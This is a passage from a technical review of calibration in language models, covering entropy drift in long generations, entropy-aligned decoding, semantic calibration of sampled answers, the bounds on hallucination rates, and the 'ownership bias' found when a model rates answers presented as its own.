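Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on 19 base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families and had 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a human text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The texts were Wikipedia articles (WikiText), stories from an online forum (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests). The study used 5,000 examples per dataset for each model.

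Log loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly over the course of human text, while entropy per token kept rising over the course of the models' own text. For articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, but for code it rose less in the larger models.

In samples from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, passages with an uncertainty of about 2.5 nats per token were mostly readable, and those with 5 to 7.6 nats were incoherent. Passages below 1 nat tended to be repetitive lists or copies of training text. One of these had very low uncertainty, at 0.8 nats, but got its history wrong. It dated the outbreak of the Second World War to 1941 and said that, "following" the outbreak, a battleship took part in an event in late 1940.

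To explain why model size helps so little with prose, Cao and colleagues analyzed a simplified model that stores how often each token appeared in training. It generates text normally until it produces a token that appeared only once in training. After that, its text has higher entropy by a fixed amount C. If this happens with a small probability q per step, the chance that it has happened by step t is about qt, so the average entropy at that step rises by about qtC.

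The remaining question is how fast q shrinks with more training data. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common item has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. In a training set of m tokens, the items seen about once are those with a probability near 1/m, and their ranks are around m^(1/α). There are thus roughly m^(1/α) such items with a probability of about 1/m each, and together they have a probability of

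q ≈ constant × m^(1/α − 1).

When α is close to 1, the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps. This is because a larger training set covers items that were rare in a smaller one but also contains new items that occur only once. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare concepts behave like rare words in this respect.

They measured α for each dataset and compared the predicted exponent with the one that best fit how the gap between entropy and log loss changed with model size. The comparison assumes that model size and training data grow in proportion.

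| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With the exponent of −0.10 for prose, cutting the gap to a tenth of its size takes 10¹⁰ times as much data, because (10¹⁰)^(−0.10) = 0.1. With the exponent of −0.33 for code, it takes only about 1,000 times as much. Adding data alone is therefore a realistic way to narrow the gap for code but not for prose.

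The evidence for the theory itself is weaker. The three datasets offer little more than one comparison, between prose and code, and the formula strictly requires α above 1, a condition WikiText does not meet. The two newer model families also improved faster on prose than the older ones. Cao and colleagues speculate that this is due to a late stage of pretraining on cleaner, less varied text, but most of the developers have not published their training data. None of the models is newer than 2024, so the exponents may not describe current models.

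### Truncated sampling and instruction tuning

Base models that drift like this can still produce usable text because developers rarely sample from the full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set grows when the model's predictions are less certain. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. All three remove unlikely tokens that could derail a text, and lowering the temperature makes them rarer.

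Truncation makes a model fit human text worse because people sometimes use unlikely words. If a model is calibrated after human prefixes, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excludes up to one in ten of the tokens that a human would write next. The truncated model gives these tokens a probability of zero, so its log loss on human text is infinite. Lowering the temperature usually has a similar but milder effect, because pretraining minimizes log loss after human prefixes at a temperature of 1. Sharpening the distribution from there is like moving from 0.7 to 0.9 in the one-word example. One setting per token therefore cannot easily suit both human-written and model-generated prefixes.

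Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and confirmed that entropy fell and log loss rose at each step. They treat log loss on human text as a measure of diversity, because it is low only if the model gives reasonable probability to everything people write. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar for all model sizes, which may explain why developers truncate sampling from large models about as much as from small ones.

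Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss. It shifts probability toward the kind of response an assistant should give, which leaves less for the rest of human writing. In the Qwen2.5 family, both effects grew with model size. The excess entropy before tuning was about the same in large and small models, so the stronger reduction left the largest models with entropy below their log loss. In Llama 3, however, tuning seemed to widen the gap, and Cao and colleagues suspect a problem with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

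Long generations are too uncertain in some papers and language models are too certain in others, but these results are compatible. Base models sampled at a temperature of 1 drift toward too much entropy. Post-training lowers entropy, sometimes too far, and training a model on its own answers can lower it further. A developer who knows only that a model is miscalibrated can't tell whether to sharpen or flatten its distribution.

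"Too certain" also has two meanings. In entropy calibration, it means that the model's surprisal is lower on its own text than on human text. Wang and colleagues meant that the model's confidence was higher than the share of tokens it got right. A model can become less certain as it writes and still be overconfident in the second sense, if its accuracy falls faster than its confidence.

### Calibration without the loss of diversity

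In theory, a developer can correct the entropy of a model's generated text without raising log loss by adjusting the probabilities of whole texts instead of single tokens. Braverman and colleagues raise the probability of each complete text to the power 1 + a, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. They choose the a that minimizes log loss on human text. Since a = 0 gives the original model, the best a cannot give a higher log loss. At the minimum, the slope of the log loss with respect to a is zero, which implies that the adjusted model's entropy equals its log loss.

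This differs from lowering the temperature. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every token, while the global method rescales them once, over complete texts. Suppose a text starts with A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6, and that A has one possible continuation while B has six equally likely ones. Squaring the token probabilities, which is a temperature of 0.5, raises the share of B from 0.60 to 0.69. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives 0.16 for the A text and 0.01 for each of the six B texts, so the share of B falls to 0.06/0.22, or 0.27. The global method thus avoids first words that lead to uncertain continuations, while temperature sampling uses only the next token's probabilities.

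The exact calculation is impossible in practice because it sums over every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens. Several recent methods approximate the same distribution to improve reasoning. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes changes to a text and accepts or rejects them according to their likelihood. Power-SMC reweights partial texts as the model writes them, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated proposals with an approximation based on low-temperature sampling. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the first two kinds of sampler do not reproduce the intended distribution accurately with realistic amounts of computation.

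Cao and colleagues prove that a much cheaper procedure exists, with a running time that grows only polynomially. It changes the probability of each candidate token v at position t to

p̃(v | prefix) ∝ p̂(v | prefix)^(1 + a_t) · exp(−a_t · H(v)),

where H(v) is the future entropy, meaning the entropy of everything the adjusted model would write after v. A positive a_t favors likely tokens and penalizes those that lead to uncertain text. The formula is a first-order approximation of the global method.

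The procedure works backward from the last token. No tokens follow it, so its a_t only has to minimize log loss on human text. The developer then trains predictors of the entropy at that last position, uses them to fit a_t for the previous token, and continues back to the start of the text. Setting any a_t to zero leaves that position's probabilities unchanged, so the fitting never raises log loss.

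The proof of calibration replaces human tokens with generated ones, one position at a time. Suppose a human wrote everything before position t and the model writes everything after it. When a_t is set at the minimum, the expected surprisal of the whole text is the same whether the human or the model supplies token t. Repeating this replacement at every position turns a fully human text into a fully generated one without changing the expected surprisal. The expected surprisal of the human text is the log loss and that of the generated text is the entropy, so the two are equal. If the predictors are off by δ on average and the slope at each chosen a_t is within ε of zero, the log loss and entropy differ by at most 2δ + (1 + a_t)ε for each position.

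The result assumes that a developer can train predictors that stay accurate on new human prefixes. The procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, which is 100 million predictors for 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000. Generating the training data for each predictor requires sampling many complete continuations. The theorem therefore shows that the loss of diversity is avoidable in principle, but the procedure is impractical.

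A practical method has to look less far ahead. Braverman and colleagues used only the entropy of the next word, which lowered the perplexity of an LSTM's long generations by almost 20 points. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, look up to four tokens ahead. Their method, EPIC, multiplies each token's probability by exp(−a · H), where H is the entropy of those next tokens and a is fitted on held-out text. Computing H for the whole vocabulary would be far too slow, so EPIC uses upper and lower bounds on H to discard tokens that cannot be chosen in the random draw. Ahmed and Singh estimate that about four candidates per step then need a full calculation.

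For both short-range methods, the proof covers only the look-ahead entropy after human-written prefixes, so experiments must test whether the methods also correct the drift in free generation. In Ahmed and Singh's tests, the entropy of text generated with EPIC stayed close to the log loss on reference text, while the entropy of text from top-k, top-p and min-p sampling differed from it systematically.

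A ChatGPT-5 judge preferred EPIC to min-p sampling in 58% of comparisons on stories and 56% on news summaries, while the best competing methods reached 54% and 52%. EPIC's stories also overlapped less with one another than those of every other method except sampling at a temperature of 1.5, which mostly produced gibberish and won no comparisons on stories. A temperature of 1.5 raises entropy further. The writing tests did not include a temperature below 1, which is the simplest way to lower entropy.

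EPIC reached 85.4% accuracy on a random subset of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Always choosing the most likely token gave 79.3%, and the truncation methods gave 61% to 76%. All ten accuracies in the comparison are multiples of 1/82, which suggests that the subset had 82 questions and that EPIC answered five more correctly than the most-likely-token method. That lead is too small to establish that better entropy calibration makes answers more accurate.

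## Whether sampled answers are right as often as they are sampled

Semantic calibration, unlike entropy calibration, depends on whether a model's answers are true. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out that work on agreement among sampled answers has improved how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, but has seldom examined how well agreement is calibrated.

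### Grouping answers by meaning

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample a model repeatedly on one question and group the answers by meaning. They call the share of answers in the largest group the semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right as often as it is sampled, for example on 70% of the questions where the semantic confidence is 0.7.

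Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times. Three answers are "Paris", two are "It's Paris" and two are "The capital of France is Paris". Of the other three, two are Rome and one is Berlin. If the tester compares exact strings, the top answer, "Paris", has a share of 0.3. Grouping the answers by meaning raises the share for Paris to 0.7.

The score applies to the most common answer, and a single random sample is less reliable. At a calibrated confidence of 0.7, a random sample belongs to the largest group 70% of the time, and that group is right on 70% of the questions, so the sample is in the largest group and right 49% of the time. The other samples can be right when the largest group is wrong, which adds at most 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 points. A user who reads only one sample will see a right answer 49% to 58% of the time.

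Small samples also inflate the score, because the largest group is partly the largest by chance. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group's share averages 0.62 in ten samples and 0.56 in fifty. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines the value that the observed share approaches as the number of samples grows, and proves guarantees for the estimate.

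Hu and colleagues warn that grouping answers can itself introduce errors. Nakkiran and colleagues used simple text rules to extract the final result from most mathematics answers. For factual questions, they had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model shorten each answer and then judge whether two answers agreed. The confidence will be too low if the judge treats "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as different answers, and too high if it groups answers that are different.

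### Why next-token training could produce semantic calibration

Pretraining only trains a model to predict the next token, so it is not obvious why its answers should be semantically calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation that starts from how much miscalibration increases log loss.

Suppose that on questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7, the top answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every string in the top group by a factor s, then rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. With s = 0.643, the top group's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6. In general, if the confidence is c and the accuracy is a, this adjustment changes the average log loss by

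log(1 + (s − 1)c) − a · log s.

The slope of this expression at s = 1, where nothing changes, is c − a. So if confidence and accuracy differ, some s close to 1 lowers the loss, and if they are equal, no s does. In the example, the best s lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with s depending only on the confidence, can lower its loss.

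Removing a calibration error lowers the training loss by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the error. Removing a gap of one percentage point lowers the loss by only about 0.0002 nats.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining has already found every loss-reducing adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. An earlier theorem partly supports this by showing that minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks rules out improvements that smaller networks could compute. The assumption would also explain why language models differ from the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers often keep training classifiers while the classification error falls, even if the log loss on test data is rising, whereas developers of language models watch the log loss and stop before it rises.

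The calibration assumption has to hold for each kind of question tested, because errors in opposite directions on trivia and mathematics could cancel out in an average over all pretraining text. This stronger condition is called multicalibration, with the question sets as the subgroups. It requires the model to tell the sets apart, which should be easy here.

The last part concerns how a model could make the adjustment. It cannot rescale whole answers directly, because it writes one token at a time. The adjusted probability of a candidate token v has to be proportional to

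p(v | prefix) × [1 + (s − 1) · g(v)],

where g(v) is the chance that the finished answer will belong to the top group if v comes next. Suppose the model can start its answer about France with one of three tokens, and s is again 0.643.

| First token | Original probability | Chance of ending with Paris | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
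| "Rome" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

With matching changes to the later tokens, the total probability of Paris falls from 0.7 to 0.6. To find these factors, the model must estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end with each answer. It does not need to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment once it has the chances g, but they do not prove that training finds this adjustment.

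The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be semantically calibrated on questions where it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. Researchers can check this condition without an answer key.

### Experiments on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and instruction-following models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took mathematics problems from GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each of up to 10,000 questions per set, they put five solved examples in the prompt and sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets, after a written chain of thought. The researchers scored the resulting evaluations, over 650 in total,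 with a smoothed version of ECE.

Nearly all base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, Kadavath and colleagues, among others, found that calibration improved with size.

Many of the instruction-following models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. To see which kind of training was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model. The second was the base model after supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate example responses. The third was the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two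 were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining and DPO does not. But the comparison covers only one base model and its fine-tuned versions, and the theory doesn't predict how large the calibration error should be once training no longer minimizes log loss.

In another experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers had a small average effect. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested them on HotpotQA and three other question sets. They computed confidence from agreement as exp(−H), where H is the entropy over groups of answers. This gives 0.45 instead of 0.7 for the Paris example, so their ECE values cannot be compared with those of Nakkiran and colleagues.

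| Model | Average ECE before | After | Average AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.748 |

The averages combine different results for familiar and unfamiliar questions. Llama's ECE fell from 0.295 to 0.257 on HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on, but rose on each of the other three. On NQ-Open, for example, ECE rose from 0.119 to 0.169 while accuracy stayed near 45%.

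### Chain-of-thought reasoning

Base models were calibrated on both mathematics sets when they answered immediately, but became underconfident when they used a chain of thought. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak lead. For example, six of ten chains might reach the right result while the other four make different mistakes. The semantic confidence is then 0.6, far below the nearly perfect accuracy of the most common answer.

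If the most common answer is always right, its share of the samples equals the success rate of a single chain. A confidence of 0.6 is then correct for a developer who runs the model once, but much too low for one who samples many chains and uses the most common answer. Instruction-following models with a chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

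According to the theory, a chain of thought breaks calibration because the model cannot predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. The researchers tested this by training LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights on top of an unchanged model, for five Qwen2.5 base models. The adapters were trained to produce the model's distribution of final answers directly from a GSM8K question, which for chain-of-thought answers meant skipping the reasoning. Where the adapters predicted the distribution well, the original models were also well calibrated.

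The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from only 15 combinations of model and answer style, all on one question set. The combinations with poor predictions and poor calibration were those with a chain of thought, plus the smallest model answering in sentences. The correlation therefore depends largely on the difference between direct and chain-of-thought answers, which the main experiment had already found.

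The theory also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has learned a popular mistake will repeat it across samples, so the agreement among the samples will overstate how often the model is right.

### The calibration term in the hallucination bound

A semantically calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a model has no information about some people's birthdays and picks one of 365 dates at random. It picks each date with probability 1/365, and each date is right once in 365 times, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but 99.7% of its answers are false.

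Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower bound on the rate of such errors. They divide all plausible responses into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid responses. They then use the language model as a classifier, which accepts a response if the model's probability for it is above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. For birthdays, E is 364. The classifier's test set consists half of training responses and half of randomly chosen errors. If it misclassifies a share m of them, then

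error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ,

where V is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. The calibration term is

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

Here A is the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and p̂(A) and p(A) are the probabilities of this set under the model and under the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor can estimate δ by sampling responses from the model and from the training data and comparing the share of each sample that is in A.

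Pretraining keeps δ small for the same reason that it removes semantic miscalibration in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory. If a developer multiplies the probability of every response in A by s and rescales all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the log loss at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), so adjusting s would lower the loss whenever δ is not zero. Any model flexible enough to learn this adjustment should end training with a small δ.

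The δ in the bound comes from the responses below the threshold. If the training distribution gives these responses a total probability of b, the model gives them at least b − δ. For any prompt, at most V of them are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones total at most V/E. Errors below the threshold therefore have a total probability of at least b − δ − V/E. Above the threshold, the model gives each false response at least twice the weight it has in the classifier's error rate. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

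Suppose that one-fifth of the questions are about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, and that the training distribution always gives a date. Two models have memorized all the other birthdays but respond differently to questions about these people.

| Response about the missing birthdays | Error rate | δ | Lower bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | 19.9% | 0 | 19.5% |
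| "I don't know" | 0% | 0.2 | Below 0 |

Every date the second model gives is right. Its δ is large only because it abstains where the training distribution has a date. The theorem applies to models that resemble their training distribution closely enough, so it doesn't imply that a model with well-calibrated confidence in its answers must state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues stress that a developer can avoid hallucinations by building a model that abstains.

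A small δ is also a weak requirement. δ is measured at only one threshold, whereas ECE covers all levels of confidence, and δ doesn't measure which responses are true. A model that assigns every response the same probability has a δ of zero and also satisfies entropy calibration.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate the unavoidable errors from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. Facts that appear once indicate how many others are missing. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

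error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The paper summarizes this as a hallucination rate of at least 20% if 20% of birthday facts appear once, but the exact bound is looser for small N. With δ = 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. The theorem also provides an algorithm with δ = 0 and an error rate close to the singleton rate. The algorithm memorizes the answers in the data. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise guesses at random.

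An earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include prompts or the option to abstain. *Innovation* (2026) restates that paper's main result as the claim that the hallucination rate is roughly equal to the missing mass, the probability of facts missing from the training data. It adds that the basic bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus without a further assumption about how probability is spread over facts.

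### Whether sampling frequency is confidence

The hallucination theory and the theory of semantic calibration both depend on log loss. Training a model to give the best possible answer instead changes the relation between how often it gives an answer and how confident it is in that answer. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who always predicts heads will be right 60% of the time, while someone who predicts heads at random in 60% of tosses will be right only 52% of the time. The better predictor therefore gives the same answer every time despite being only 60% confident in it.

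Wagner and Abend therefore consider it a category error to treat a gap between output probability and accuracy as a calibration failure in a system trained to answer well. In their words, "the two distributions were never supposed to coincide." For unobserved outcomes, they say output probabilities match real ones under two conditions: the system's beliefs are correct, and it chooses answers in proportion to those beliefs. The second condition is irrational for a system whose only goal is to be right.

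Their argument explains why training for accuracy can damage semantic calibration without any loss of knowledge. On the earlier questions, where a model has a calibrated confidence of 0.7, a single sampled answer is right at most 58% of the time. If the model always gives its top choice instead, accuracy rises to 70%, but agreement among samples rises to 100%, so the ECE on these questions goes from zero to 0.3. This agrees with the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in most post-trained models.

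The argument is weaker for base models, because log loss does not reward putting all the probability on the best guess. A model that did so would have an infinite loss whenever the guess was wrong. The argument is also weaker when the text comes from an author who knows the facts. An encyclopedia author knows that the capital of France is Paris, so a model's uncertainty about what the author will write is uncertainty about the fact itself, which its probabilities can express.

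Wagner and Abend show that text probabilities equal event probabilities if the writer has observed the outcome and always reports it faithfully. They consider this uncommon, because writers often leave out what is obvious. For example, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. The results on trivia and directly answered mathematics suggest that such biases are small enough in those areas for how often a model samples an answer to track how often that answer is right.

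Forecasts are a harder case, even for base models. If the training text consists of pundits naming their favorites, the model should learn to name a team as often as pundits pick it, rather than as often as the team wins. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test this, because all four of their question sets have settled answers.

Semantic calibration is a measurable match between agreement among a model's sampled answers and their accuracy over a set of questions. A developer can rely on that match for similar questions whatever produces it, even if the model's frequencies are not its beliefs. The objection therefore limits when semantic calibration is useful but does not refute it. Frequency is a reasonable measure of confidence for a base model that answers familiar kinds of questions directly at a temperature of 1. For a post-trained model, a developer has to measure the match before relying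 on frequency. A poor match would not show that the model lacks usable information about its own reliability.

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, some of this information remained in the samples. Agreement between samples still had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 after reinforcement learning, whereas it would have been 0.5 if the models had always given the same answer to a given question. When the researchers also rewarded right answers for agreeing with other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing, the average AUROC rose to between 0.80 and 0.87 and the average ECE fell to between 0.11 and 0.13. How informative sampling frequency is after reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the developer rewards.

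Wagner and Abend would rather have the model state a probability. A system meant to be accurate has no reason to round 60% up to certainty when asked how likely heads is. Stating a probability also avoids having to decide whether "probably heads" belongs in the same group as "heads". They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but think better models and training can correct this.

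Kalai and colleagues propose a test that requires neither sampling frequencies nor a stated percentage. The prompt gives a confidence target t and a scoring rule under which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average. A developer can repeat the test with different targets to check whether the model abstains when it should, even if it gives the same answer every time it does respond.

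## Confidence in answers presented as the model's own

Semantic confidence takes dozens of samples per question. Asking the model how likely one of its answers is to be right, using P(True) or a stated percentage, takes fewer. These ratings are often too high, which suggests that models rate answers higher because they appear to be their own. It doesn't establish this, because a model can rate its own answers higher than other answers for three reasons, and only one depends on who appears to have written the answer.

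### Selection, shared mistakes and attribution

The most harmless reason for higher confidence in a model's own answers is selection, because a model mostly writes answers to which it already assigns high probability. Suppose it gives four possible answers calibrated probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its average confidence over the four is 0.25, but its average confidence in the answers it samples is 0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.52. The higher confidence is justified because those samples are also right 52% of the time.

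Shared mistakes cause overconfidence. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" and then approve it, because it uses the same weights to write and judge answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had two recent models answer 99 trivia questions and then answer each one three more times. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. Shared mistakes appear as a negative covariance in the density-ratio identity because, among answers with the same confidence, those the model is more likely to write are wrong more often.

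A model shows an attribution effect if it is more confident in the same answer when the conversation presents that answer as the model's own. This effect violates the identity's assumption that an answer gets the same confidence in both settings. If presenting answers as the model's own raises its confidence in each by d, the average residual falls by d, however well calibrated the score was on the benchmark.

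### P(True) on a model's own samples

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on benchmark answers and on the model's own samples, labeling both "Proposed Answer". They noted that a language model has no explicit means of distinguishing text it wrote from text it received from someone else. Because the label was the same, it can't explain why P(True) was worse on the model's own samples. The remaining explanations are selection, shared mistakes and the difficulty of the answers themselves.

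The researchers had models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters judge one another's answers. Larger models were better judges, but smaller models' answers were easier for judges of every size to sort into right and wrong. A small model could therefore judge its own answers more easily than a large model's.

Self-evaluation improved when the model saw several of its own samples. The researchers sampled five answers to a question, listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and asked the model whether a particular one was right. If the question was who the third American president was, the list might contain James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington, and the model might be asked whether Monroe was correct. The list shows the alternatives and how often each answer recurs, which is the information semantic calibration relies on. Seeing the list helped significantly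 on arithmetic, trivia and filling in a missing word, but less on programming and school mathematics, where the models wrote out whole solutions. One likely reason is that long solutions rarely match closely enough for the model to see that they agree.

Combining the five samples with 20 worked examples gave the best Brier scores. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were still right much more often than answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

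Self-evaluation can also be underconfident. Meyer and colleagues asked for P(True) on each fixed answer in a separate request. DeepSeek Flash gave an average of 0.776, although 90.9% of its answers were right. For Sonnet 5, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.959 and an ECE of 0.075. These figures are imprecise because each model made only eight or nine errors, and they depended heavily on grading. Automatic matching had marked four right answers from DeepSeek and three from Sonnet as wrong, and such mistakes make justified confidence look like overconfidence.

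### Moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's

Chat models receive text in a chat template, which marks each passage as the user's or the assistant's turn. The model's earlier replies appear in the assistant's turn, so a tester can present any text as the model's own by putting it there. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this method to measure attribution in six open-weight models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion.

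To separate the effect of the chat template from that of instruction tuning, they first tested the base models, the tuned models with a plain prompt, and the tuned models with the chat template. They measured confidence using the probabilities of the four option letters, P(True), a stated percentage, or a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The table gives the average ECE over the six models on MMLU.

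| Model and prompt | Letter probability | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, answer in assistant's turn | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, answer in user's turn | – | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Instruction tuning caused most of the loss in calibration, although it raised accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8%. The template caused much less, and with P(True) it lowered the ECE of three of the six models.

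The last two rows show the results of the attribution test. In one version, the user asked the question, the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, and the user then asked for a confidence rating. In the other, the user supplied both the question and the answer. Putting the answer in the assistant's turn raised average ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. ECE rose for all 18 combinations of model and method, significantly for 15. Average confidence rose by 0.158, 0.181 and 0.268 respectively.

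Only one of the four options can be correct, so a consistent model's confidence ratings for them should add up to 100%. The average totals were about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, and 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's turn. Presenting answers as the model's own raised the totals further above 100%, but the models were overconfident even without it.

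Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the observed effect an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model implicitly treats any answer it seems to have given as reliable, since it would otherwise have given a different one.

The effect also appeared on other tasks and in GPT-5.2, a commercial model. The table shows how much higher the ECE was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

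| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options, six models | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.261 |
| MMLU without options, six models | 0.063 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), six models | 0.142 | 0.080 | 0.139 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions), six models | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.080 |
| MMLU with options, GPT-5.2 | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.113 |

The difference varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, it was at most 0.02 for the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with every method tested, but 0.294 for the smaller Qwen3 with P(True).

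### How much the remedy achieves

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This needs no retraining and works through an ordinary chat interface. In the MMLU test, it brought the tuned models' calibration closer to that of the base models, and the tuned models' confidence phrases were even better calibrated than the base models'.

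This improvement is smaller than the ECE figures suggest. Exactly one option in four is right, so a constant confidence of 0.25 for every option would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answers in the user's turn, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases. Only phrases scored better than the constant, and only because of the two Qwen3 models, which scored about 0.06. For percentages, the remedy lowered the ECE by about as much as it lowered average confidence. Since three-quarters of the options are wrong, almost any general reduction in confidence would have helped.

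A reader usually sees only the option the model chose, and the tuned models' choices were right about 73% of the time. Lowering confidence by an amount that suits all four options could make the ratings of these choices too low. The tests without options are better evidence for the remedy because the model rates a single answer and accuracy is not fixed at 25%. In those tests, ECE was also lower for every model and method when the answer was in the user's turn.

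### What the comparison isolates

In the multiple-choice test, the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, including those the model would not have chosen. Both versions contain the same answers to the same questions, so neither selection nor shared mistakes can explain the difference. The test therefore measures how confidence changes when a tester attributes an arbitrary answer to the model, rather than calibration on the model's own outputs.

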